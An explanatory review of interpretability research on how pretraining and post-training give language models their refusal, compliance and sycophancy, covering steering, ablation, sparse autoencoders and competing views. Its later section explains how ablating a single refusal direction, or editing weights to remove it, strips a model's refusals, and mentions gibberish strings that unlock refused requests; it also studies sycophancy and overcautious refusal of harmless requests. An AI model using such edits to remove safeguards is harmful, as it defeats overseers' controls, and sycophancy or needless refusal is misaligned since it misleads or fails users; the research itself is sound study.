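# Where language models' compliance and refusal come from: the interpretability evidence

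## How a text predictor becomes an assistant, and how its activations are read

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further. As a result, they answer questions, refuse some requests, tend to side with the user, and keep a recognisable character. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, have linked each of these behaviours to patterns in the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

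Where those patterns come from is less settled. A model might learn concepts of wrongdoing or deference from human writing, and later training might only link them to behaviour. Or later training might create new mechanisms, which need not match any concept a person would recognise. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing how developers train assistants and how researchers read a network's internals.

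### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and adjusts its weights so that it puts more probability on the token that came next. The result is a base model. The Allen Institute for AI has published this whole process for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main pretraining stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The models were then trained on 100 billion tokens of text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, a stage called "midtraining". The version with 7 billion parameters was then trained on 50 billion more tokens from long documents.

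A base model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then added that Jeb Bush governed Florida, that the president signed an order on faith-based organisations, that a treaty on plant varieties had an amendment, and that 2009 began on a Thursday. This is a plausible continuation of a web page.

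Everything after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example requests with the answers they want and wrap each pair in a chat template, a set of fixed markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. They then train the model on these examples with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. The Tülu 3 recipe, also from the Allen Institute, used about a million such examples, most of them written by other language models.

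Preference training works on whole answers instead of single tokens. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model $r$ that predicts which answer people would favour. They then adjust the assistant $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

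where $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model as it stood before this stage. The second term penalises the assistant for drifting away from that starting point. It limits drift in output probabilities only, and places no direct limit on what happens inside. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model: it raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one.

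In training, "preference" no longer always means a person's choice between answers. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, and trained Olmo to prefer the larger model's, without having people compare the answers.

The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem and earns a reward only if a program verifies the result (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024, *Tülu 3*). This suits mathematics and code. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also covers general chat, where another language model grades the responses.

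Tülu 3 405B is the Llama base model from above after all three stages. Lambert gave it the same unfinished sentence about 2006. It answered that George W. Bush was president, added the dates of his two terms, and stopped. The base model already had this fact, and post-training changed what the model did with it. It is harder to tell whether refusal and flattery follow the same pattern, partly because developers spread the relevant examples across stages. In the recipe for the 7B reasoning version of Olmo 3, three safety collections supply about 4% of the SFT prompts and about 6% of the prompts for preference training. A finished model's refusals could come from either stage, or from neither.

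### Activations and the residual stream

Inside the network each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B), and each layer revises that vector. These intermediate vectors are the activations. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ passes through layer $l$ in two steps:

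$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, never later ones. The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. Both add their output to what was there before, so each position carries a running sum from the first layer to the last. Interpretability researchers call this sum the residual stream, and the standard account of it comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Layers use the stream to pass information to later layers. *Talking Heads* found that, in two language models, early layers write information into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read it from there.

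After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, so any information the answer depends on has to reach that position. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, points out that when a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, information from the text has to travel through the positions after it. Arditi and colleagues therefore take their measurements at the template markers that follow the user's request.

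Base models have had no training on the chat template, so researchers usually query them with plain text. A difference between a base model and the assistant trained from it may then come from the prompt rather than the training. Laubrock therefore runs both models on an identical plain prompt and marks comparisons across formats as confounded.

### Finding a direction and testing it

The simplest way to find a concept in activation space is to subtract one average from another. Take a set of texts $A$ that have some property and a set $B$ that lack it, record the activation $h$ for each text at one layer and position, and compute

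$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} h(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} h(t)$$

The direction $v$ represents truthfulness when the two sets are true and false statements, and refusal when they are harmful and harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind to find the refusal direction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations had only two dimensions and a model read one true and one false statement about which country Paris is in, then did the same for Seattle. The true statements give (5, 5) for Paris and (3, 5) for Seattle, with mean (4, 5). The false ones give (2, 1) and (0, 1), with mean (1, 1). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives $v$ = (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $\hat{v}$ = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of an activation with $\hat{v}$ is the activation's component along that direction, which is 7 for the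 true statement about Paris and 2 for the false one.

Two interventions use this vector. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activation, $h' = h + c \cdot v$, and the model continues computing from the changed activation. Ablation removes the activation's component along the vector, $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$.

| Statement | Activation | Component along the direction | After steering (c = 1) | After ablation |
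|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, true | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (8, 9) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Paris, false | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (5, 5) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Seattle, true | (3, 5) | 5.8 | (6, 9) | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| Seattle, false | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (3, 5) | (−0.48, 0.36) |

Steering moves each false statement's activation exactly onto that of its true partner. If the model now answers "true", adding the direction is enough to produce that answer. Ablation makes the activations for the true and false versions identical but keeps those for Paris and Seattle distinct. If the model can no longer label statements as true or false but can still name the city, its true/false answers depended on the direction. Real activations never cancel this neatly. The averages also include any other difference between the two sets, such as topic or sentence length, so a direction that changes the model's answers may not represent truth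 alone.

Many studies train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, and report its accuracy without intervening. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, in one of Laubrock's experiments, six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock scored sensitivity with d′, a measure on which 0 is chance and negative values mean that a judge ranks the texts backwards. On short chat messages, the probes reached a median d′ of 1.35. The post-trained Gemma 3 12B scored −0.81 when asked directly with the plain prompt, even though its activations contained the information.

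The probes also revealed little about the models in particular, since a classifier that used only word frequencies scored 1.73 on the same messages. In a second experiment, on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect it. Post-training corrected those answers, a change that the probe results alone would not have shown.

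Interventions need their own controls, because almost any large push to a network's activations changes its output. Laubrock compared each real direction with 100 control directions: 50 random directions drawn from the space in which the activations mostly vary, and 50 differences between random halves of the same class. The strength of the push also matters, and in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) set it as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer. Activations change in size during training, so without this scaling the same $c$ would be a relatively larger push at some checkpoints than at others.

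### Comparing directions between models

A question about origin needs the same direction measured at two points in training. The quickest comparison is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The invented direction (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.96 with (4, 3) and of 0 with (4, −3). In two dimensions a middling value means little, but in 4,096 dimensions two random vectors typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, and 0.3 is a good deal more than chance. (Activations bunch together in part of the space, so the true baseline is somewhat higher than for purely random vectors.)

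Transfer is the causal version of the comparison. Forward transfer uses a direction from the base model to steer or ablate in the post-trained model, and backward transfer does the reverse. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested forward transfer with truthfulness directions in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how far steering moved the model's answer towards the opposite verdict, as a share of the distance it could have moved. On statements about cities, the share was 0.88 with the post-trained model's own direction and 0.90 with the base model's. Both directions came from statements on other subjects, so the match is hard to attribute to something peculiar to sentences about cities. For refusal, they found only limited forward transfer.

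When a direction from the base model steers the assistant, the assistant still responds to something that existed before post-training. If the direction fails to steer the assistant, post-training may have replaced it, or the researchers may have extracted a poor one from the base model, whose answers are less orderly. When a direction from the assistant steers the base model, the base model already has the later processing that turns the direction into behaviour, even if ordinary prompts seldom activate it.

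Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for character traits from very early in Olmo 3's pretraining. These directions steered the finished assistant, even though their cosine with the directions at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. This is probably because a unit vector with a cosine of 0.3 to another is 0.3 times that vector plus about 0.95 times a perpendicular unit vector, so a strong enough push along the early direction is also a moderate push along the late one. So neither a low cosine nor successful steering with an early direction is enough to show whether training built a new mechanism or left the old one unchanged.

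### Features

Difference of means requires the researcher to name the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) drop that requirement. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of vectors from a large dictionary, under a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0$$

Each dictionary vector $d_i$ is a feature, $f_i$ is how active it is on a given token, and $b$ is a constant offset. Three features are enough for the invented example. The first, (0.6, 0.8), is more active on true statements than on false ones. The second, (0.8, −0.6), is active for Paris, and the third, (−0.8, 0.6), for Seattle. The true statement about Paris is then 7 parts "true" and 1 part "Paris". The example has more features than dimensions, as do real SAEs, which may have tens of thousands of features.

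This procedure produces features without labels, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short label such as "villains in fiction". The label is a hypothesis about the feature. Because it is based on the strongest examples, it may fit weaker ones badly. It also summarises what the texts have in common for a human reader, which is awkward when the question is whether the model's concepts resemble human ones. Steering with a feature tests its effect on behaviour but can't settle whether the label was right.

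### What open checkpoints add

By studying a finished assistant alone, researchers can learn what it contains now. If they also have its base model, they can examine what was there before post-training. Many developers don't publish the base model. Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no public base version. Even when both models are available, comparing them shows only the combined effect of all post-training.

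A few developers release a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from every training stage. Lambert and colleagues published the SFT, DPO and final versions of Tülu 3. *Coopshift* (2026) compares base, SFT and preference-trained models across seven model lines released this way. Olmo 3 has the most detailed series, with checkpoints from within each stage. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 21 from the first stage of pretraining, from step 0 to step 1,413,814. Comparing checkpoints can show when a change occurred during training. In OLMo 2, an earlier model in the family, Laubrock found that sensitivity to AI authorship on textbook summaries fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT and then changed little over the next two stages.

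When training data is public, researchers can investigate which examples caused a behaviour. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers also published their data and checkpoints. They extracted a direction for sycophancy, checked that it steered the models, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. They acknowledge that this measurement can suggest a cause but not prove it. Rerunning the training comes closer to proof. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) repeats Olmo 3's DPO stage on separate parts of its data and compares how often the resulting models agree with users. Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of its original SFT conversations, with or without about 2,000 labelled judgements of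 authorship. Adding correctly labelled judgements improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed its answers on chat messages.

These models only approximate the assistants most people use. They are mostly small, and their training is simpler. Lambert describes leading developers in 2026 running many rounds of post-training, and some developers training separate specialist models before distilling them into one. The public record of Tülu 3's training is also incomplete, since it builds on Llama and Meta has not released Llama's pretraining text.

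A subtler problem with Olmo 3 is that its "base" model has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later training. A researcher who wants to avoid that can use the last checkpoint before midtraining, although web pages collected in recent years also contain plenty of chatbot transcripts.

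## Three views of where compliance and refusal come from

Researchers disagree about how much of an assistant's behaviour post-training creates. The selection view holds that a base model can already write as a character who declines, flatters or obeys, and that post-training selects which character answers the user. The installation view holds that the training signal creates the behaviour, so quirks in the signal produce quirks in the behaviour. A middle view holds that the model learns the relevant concepts in pretraining and that post-training connects them to behaviour. The correct view could differ between refusal and sycophancy, and few researchers hold any of the three without qualification.

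### Selection: the assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is the fullest statement of the selection view. Its argument starts with what predicting text requires. One of its examples is a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. Continuing the story requires some account of what each of them knows and intends, and so does continuing a politician's speech or an argument on a web forum. Pretraining therefore leaves the model able to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.

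A developer can get a crude assistant from a base model without further training by writing a transcript in which "Assistant" is helpful and letting the model continue it. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training refines this character's traits, but the model still simulates a character.

They don't claim the idea is original. They cite Andreas (2022) and a writer known as janus (2022) for the idea that language models learn to model agents, and list nostalgebraist (2025) among others who have discussed the broader picture. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) infers that a base model should already contain all the "ingredients" of the assistant's persona, which is the implication most relevant to where compliance and refusal come from.

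The view also covers how training generalises. Given a request $x$ and a trained answer $y$, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer. In the strictest version, which they consider somewhat too strong, fine-tuning resembles Bayesian updating over characters $c$:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially assigns 95% probability to the character of a careful programmer and 5% to a malicious one. The careful programmer slips a security hole into 1% of programs, and the malicious one into half of them. After one example of insecure code, the probability of the malicious character rises to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.0095), or 72%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would probably have supplied it, and the probability would stay at 5%. Real models show a similar pattern. Fine-tuning on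 insecure code can make a model express a wish to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment, and adding an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts prevents it.

The same arithmetic shows that the view only loosely constrains the outcome. If the model also considers a careless programmer, who leaves holes half the time and has a starting probability of 20% (taken from the careful programmer's share), the probability of malice rises from 5% to only 19%. The view could fit either a dramatic or a slight change in behaviour, because nobody measured the likelihoods in advance. It does predict the direction of change, provided that malicious programmers leave holes more often than the average character the model considers.

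Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect training to reuse characters. First, post-training may teach little that is new and mostly draw out abilities the base model already has, though they cite a study in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Second, reuse is easy, because post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues in which one party behaves like a knowledgeable and decent person, and the model can already simulate such people. They compare this to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers.

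Their evidence from inside the network includes SAE features for sycophancy and secrecy. These features are active on pretraining text in which people show the trait, and adding them to the activations makes the assistant show it too. They also cite work on an "Assistant Axis", a direction that separates assistant-like characters from others and exists before post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) presents its own emotion results as support, because probes detected emotion as accurately in base models as in their post-trained versions. This supports the claim that the representations are inherited, but it doesn't show that a character uses them.

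### Where the selection view is least sure of itself

Some model behaviours don't look like those of any character. Models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Researchers have also found near-gibberish strings that make models comply with requests they normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute all of this to a model simulating the Assistant badly, much as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a character who does. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic but less convincing for refusal, because a meaningless string gives a character no reason to stop refusing.

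The Assistant's preferences also affect text outside the Assistant's lines, which would not happen if the model were purely a predictor of text. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one, and cut the message off just before the result. The model continued it with the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Across many such prompts, its base model typically gave each side about 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject when a plain document, with no assistant speaking, began to list dangerous instructions.

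Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. The possibilities they consider range from a "shoggoth", an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons, to an "operating system" that runs the character and has no aims. Even a model of the operating-system kind could have small additions, such as a filter that blocks some content whichever character is speaking. A refusal produced by such a filter would come from an installed mechanism, in a model that otherwise fits the selection view.

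The intermediate view is that a simple mechanism, a "router", picks which character the model plays. If a developer trained a model to keep users engaged, the router could learn to pick whichever character a given user found engaging, even though no character had that goal. Sycophancy could arise this way without a sycophantic character.

Few features appear only after post-training (under 1% in one study that Marks and colleagues cite), but those that do often concern refusal, false information or the chat template. This also suggests that post-training may reuse features from pretraining for most of what a model represents, but not for refusal.

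### Installation: the training signal builds the behaviour

The best-known argument that training installs sycophancy starts with human raters. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. A reward model fitted to these preferences scores agreement more highly, and training an assistant to maximize those scores teaches it to agree.

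Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turned this into mathematics. The RLHF objective, a reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from a reference model, has an exact solution if training is perfect:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a weight that grows with its reward. Now take a user who states a false belief. Let $p$ be the reference model's probability of agreeing, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. After training, the probability of agreeing is

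$$p^* = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

which exceeds $p$ exactly when $m_1 > m_0$ (and $p$ is neither 0 nor 1). If the reference model agrees 20% of the time and agreeing answers carry twice the weight, the trained model agrees 33% of the time. If the reference model never agrees, neither does the trained one.

Shapira and colleagues also worked out when human comparisons produce such a tilt. Agreement has to win by a large enough average margin, measured in log-odds. Winning most comparisons isn't sufficient, because a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins. A rater who isn't flattering anyone may still prefer the agreeing answer because they share the user's misconception and think the answer is correct.

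To measure how often reward models favor agreement with a user's wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested or pressed for a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Sampling more answers and keeping the one with the highest reward made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the rest.

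This result counts against the strongest form of the claim. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) calls sycophancy "a structural feature of positive-preference training" that no quantity of preference data can remove, yet the reward favoured correction on most of these prompts. The formula also starts from a model that already agrees some of the time, so it explains how the tendency grows but not where it came from or what happens inside the network. In the three model families that Yang and colleagues examined, the SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the preference-trained ones, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. If a stage of training does introduce sycophancy, it may come before preference training.

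For refusal, the evidence comes from varying the wording of refusals in the training data. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with safe answers. They changed only the form of the safe answers. Some began with a stock refusal and then gave reasons, while others gave only the reasons. They tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

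With the stock refusal, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the harmless questions in one test set. With reasons alone, it answered 71%. In both cases it complied with 2% of the requests in a standard harmful set. In a second harmful set, it complied with 2% with the stock refusal and 6% with reasons alone. So the wording considerably affected how often the model refused harmless questions, but had much less effect on how often it refused plainly harmful requests.

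In another version, Kim and Kim replaced the stock refusal with "Thank you for asking!" The model then answered 44% of the harmless questions, nearly as few as with a real refusal. This is hard to explain by selection, since a polite opening hardly suggests an overcautious character. A simpler explanation is that a fixed opening makes the model more likely to react to surface cues in the request.

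In another test, they added the stock refusal only to training answers whose requests contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the answer rate for harmless questions containing it fell from 88% to 72%. When it was "steal", the rate fell from 64% to 52%. The results for "money" are less clear, because the answer rate for money questions fell from 60% to 42% even when the refusals were attached to a different word.

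One of Kim and Kim's experiments complicates the installation reading. They put a few example dialogues in the prompt and did no fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B answered 81% of the harmless questions when the safety examples gave only reasons, and 52% when they also contained stock refusals. Since the weights never changed, the base model must already have been able to become overcautious when its prompt contained many refusals. This is roughly what one would expect on the selection view. Kim and Kim did not test the neutral opening in this experiment, which would have been the more telling comparison.

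*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) is a case study of activations in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. In the base model, the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests gave a direction that had almost no effect on refusal. By the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint, the model had a direction that did affect refusal, and its orientation changed little during later training stages.

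Labunets explains the refusal direction by the first word of refusals. In SFT, each example pushes the final activation towards the output vector of the token that should come next. If most refusals start the same way, training on hundreds of different harmful requests pushes activations the same way each time, which would naturally produce a single shared direction. Labunets calculated that training on refusals would move activations along the refusal direction, and that training on other answers would move them the opposite way.

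The main axis of these changes only partly matched the refusal direction in a middle layer, with an average cosine of 0.56. The calculation also used the finished model instead of replaying its original training. Fine-tuning the model to refuse harmless chemistry questions gives more direct evidence. When the refusals had more varied opening words, they were spread over more directions. The wording of refusals therefore affects the geometry of refusal, at least in a small model. It could do so whether or not the model already had a concept of harm.

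### The middle view: inherited concepts, new connections

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) presented an early version of the middle view. It argued that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, because simple classifiers could tell harmful from ordinary requests after the first few layers with more than 95% accuracy. Post-training then only had to tie that distinction to an answer. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about moral language more broadly, describing post-training as "selective rewiring" of structure that pretraining had already produced.

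Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured the two halves separately in 18 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For recognition, they trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests. For refusal, they converted the residual stream at each layer into scores $z$ for possible next tokens and compared a set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusing tokens with a set $\mathcal{C}$ of complying ones:

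$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{k \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_k(h)} \;-\; \log \sum_{k \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_k(h)}$$

The change in this score across a component shows how much the component moves the model towards refusal. Weng and colleagues took the difference between harmful and harmless requests so that a general tendency to refuse would cancel out.

Probes could already separate the requests in base models, and post-training did not make the probes systematically more accurate. But the MLP layers' push towards refusal grew in all 18 pairs and became more specific. In base models, the MLPs pushed towards refusal tokens only 1.10 times as strongly as towards matched control words, and after post-training the ratio was 4.20. The share of the MLPs' positive push that came from the final quarter of the network rose from 23% before post-training to 64% afterwards.

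The main comparison used a chat template only for the post-trained models, but the increase persisted in all six pairs that Weng and colleagues tested on identical input. The measure's reliance on a list of refusing words is a more serious limit, because a base model that declines in another way, such as by having a character change the subject, could score low.

The clearest example of the middle view comes from research on reasoning rather than safety. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They found a direction in the activations of the Llama 3.1 8B base model that caused backtracking in a reasoning model trained from it, but not in the base model itself. Fine-tuning seems to have given this representation, which came from pretraining,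 its effect on behaviour.

Results on other behaviours fit this pattern. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) reviews studies in which fine-tuning put a thin "wrapper" around an existing ability, improved an existing circuit, or taught the model when to use one. For sycophancy, *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) found that base models already recognise who a text is addressed to, and that post-training strengthens the link between that recognition and agreement.

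### Three questions that need separate answers

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different findings as answers to a single question about whether a behaviour "comes from pretraining". It helps to ask three things:

1. Is the representation present before post-training?
2. Does it already drive the behaviour there?
3. Would a person recognise what it represents?

Ward's direction is present in the base model but doesn't drive its behaviour. Refusal may be present in base models and affect their behaviour, though only weakly. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined three base models that refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests in one test set. They froze the weights and searched for a small set of MLP neurons that could produce refusals without the other MLP neurons. Switching off that set, less than 1% of the total, reduced refusals on the same requests to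 zero. In a separate test, switching off the same proportion of neurons at random did much less damage to the models' safety.

Something in these base models therefore already drives refusal, though only for some requests. But the search favored sets of neurons that produced refusals, and separate searches on one checkpoint found sets that overlapped by only 26%. Yu and colleagues may have found several of many possible ways to produce a refusal, and their result doesn't show whether any of those neurons represent wrongdoing, caution or just a common way to start a sentence.

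How easily people recognise a mechanism doesn't show whether it formed in pretraining or post-training. Post-training could create a new feature that anyone would call "refusing", and some useful statistical patterns that no one has a word for could come from pretraining. Researchers who find an unfamiliar mechanism in an assistant therefore still have to look for it in the base model before attributing it to post-training.

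The table shows what each view predicts for four kinds of evidence. Marks and colleagues state the selection view's predictions about transfer and readability, and most of the other entries are inferences from the positions above.

| Evidence | Selection | Installation | Middle view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward transfer | A trait direction from the base model steers the assistant | Little effect, because the mechanism is new | Directions for inherited concepts steer the assistant |
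| Steering in the base model | The behaviour appears when the text has a character who could show it | Little effect, even with the assistant's own direction | Little effect on behaviour, although probes can read the concept |
| Wording of the training data | Matters when it implies a different sort of character | Matters even when it implies nothing about character | Changes what triggers the behaviour more than it changes the concept |
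| Readability | High, since the traits come from human text | Not assured; the mechanism may follow surface patterns | High for the concept, uncertain for its link to behaviour |

Successful forward transfer is evidence against pure installation, but steering in the base model is needed to distinguish the other two views, since forward transfer would occur under both. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also ran that test, steering each of 17 pretraining checkpoints with its own persona directions. A failure in the base model is weaker evidence than a success, because the model may need a prompt in which a character has occasion to refuse or flatter.

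Sensitivity to training data likewise supports installation only when the data carry no information about character. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models fine-tuned on stories picked up the behaviour of whichever character most resembled an assistant. That effect was large, but it is the kind that selection predicts. The neutral opening in Kim and Kim's experiment is a better test because a thank-you carries so little information about the speaker.

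The readability row is the hardest to score because, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, inherited representations may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, current methods would find mostly inherited representations whichever view was right.

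## Whether refusal is present before safety training

In many chat models, a single direction in the activations controls refusal. Researchers have looked for that direction in base models and have also moved it between base and chat models. They now agree that some base models decline harmful requests, but disagree about how much of the base model's mechanism remains in the chat model.

### One direction in 13 chat models

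Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a candidate direction at every layer and template marker by taking a difference of means. They kept the direction that best removed refusals when ablated and best produced them when added, as long as it had little effect on other outputs. This selection works well only if the model refuses often enough for the effect to show, which matters for base models.

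Ablating the chosen direction at every layer and position nearly eliminated refusals. Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 95% of harmful requests before the ablation and 1% after. A separate classifier still rated 15% of its answers as safe, since an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, a larger Llama 3 model with the direction removed explained that there is none. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

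A developer, or an attacker, can make the ablation permanent by editing the weights. For every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

$$W' = W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\mathsf T} W$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the unit refusal direction. The edited model can no longer write anything along $\hat{r}$. In other respects it changes little: Llama 3 8B scored 65.0% on a broad test of knowledge after the edit and 65.8% before. The edit also doesn't work by blocking stock phrases. When Arditi and colleagues told the edited model to say "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb", it did so.

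Llama 2 is a partial exception. Its chat models come with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions to avoid harmful content. The edited 7B model complied with 80% of the requests in a standard harmful set without this prompt, but only 23% with it. Edited Qwen models showed no such difference, even when Arditi and colleagues gave them Llama's prompt. Llama 2 may therefore have a second route to refusal that depends on explicit instructions.

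Arditi and colleagues then asked whether safety training creates the refusal direction. They took four chat models and their base versions, ran harmful and harmless requests through each, and measured the cosine similarity between the final activation and the chat model's refusal direction. In both the base and chat models, the similarity was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the representation already exists in the base model and that fine-tuning repurposes it for refusal.

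This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a direction can have several parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chat model's direction is

$$\hat{r} = 0.6\,\hat{h} + 0.8\,\hat{u}$$

where $\hat{h}$ separates harmful topics from harmless ones in both models, and $\hat{u}$ is at right angles to it and has a role only after post-training. If harmful requests put the base model's activations 10 units further along $\hat{h}$, they also put them 6 units further along $\hat{r}$. The base model would seem to have the refusal direction even though it never used $\hat{u}$. The measurement shows that the base model tells the two kinds of request apart along some part of the direction. It can't show that the base model has any means of refusing, and Arditi and colleagues in fact wrote that base models don't refuse harmful requests.

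### Base models that refuse

That claim proved too strong. Later in 2024, a second group of researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They presented each request as a user's turn and let the model write the assistant's reply. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models.

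The group then extracted refusal directions from both versions of each model and tested them in the base model. In Qwen and Gemma, adding either direction raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88% and made the base model refuse harmless requests too. Ablating the direction nearly eliminated the base models' existing refusals. This backward transfer suggests that these two base models already had the processing that turns the direction into a refusal. The group concluded that chat training mostly strengthens what is already there.

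LLaMA 1 behaved differently. Its base model also refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt sentences, whereas its chat version, Vicuna 7B, gave long moral explanations. Steering with the base model's own direction often produced what the group called "incompetent refusals", in which the model declines because it doesn't understand the request or doesn't know how to fulfil it. Adding a direction made the base model refuse more, but ablating one didn't stop it from refusing. In Vicuna, ablating its own direction worked, but ablating the base model's direction didn't.

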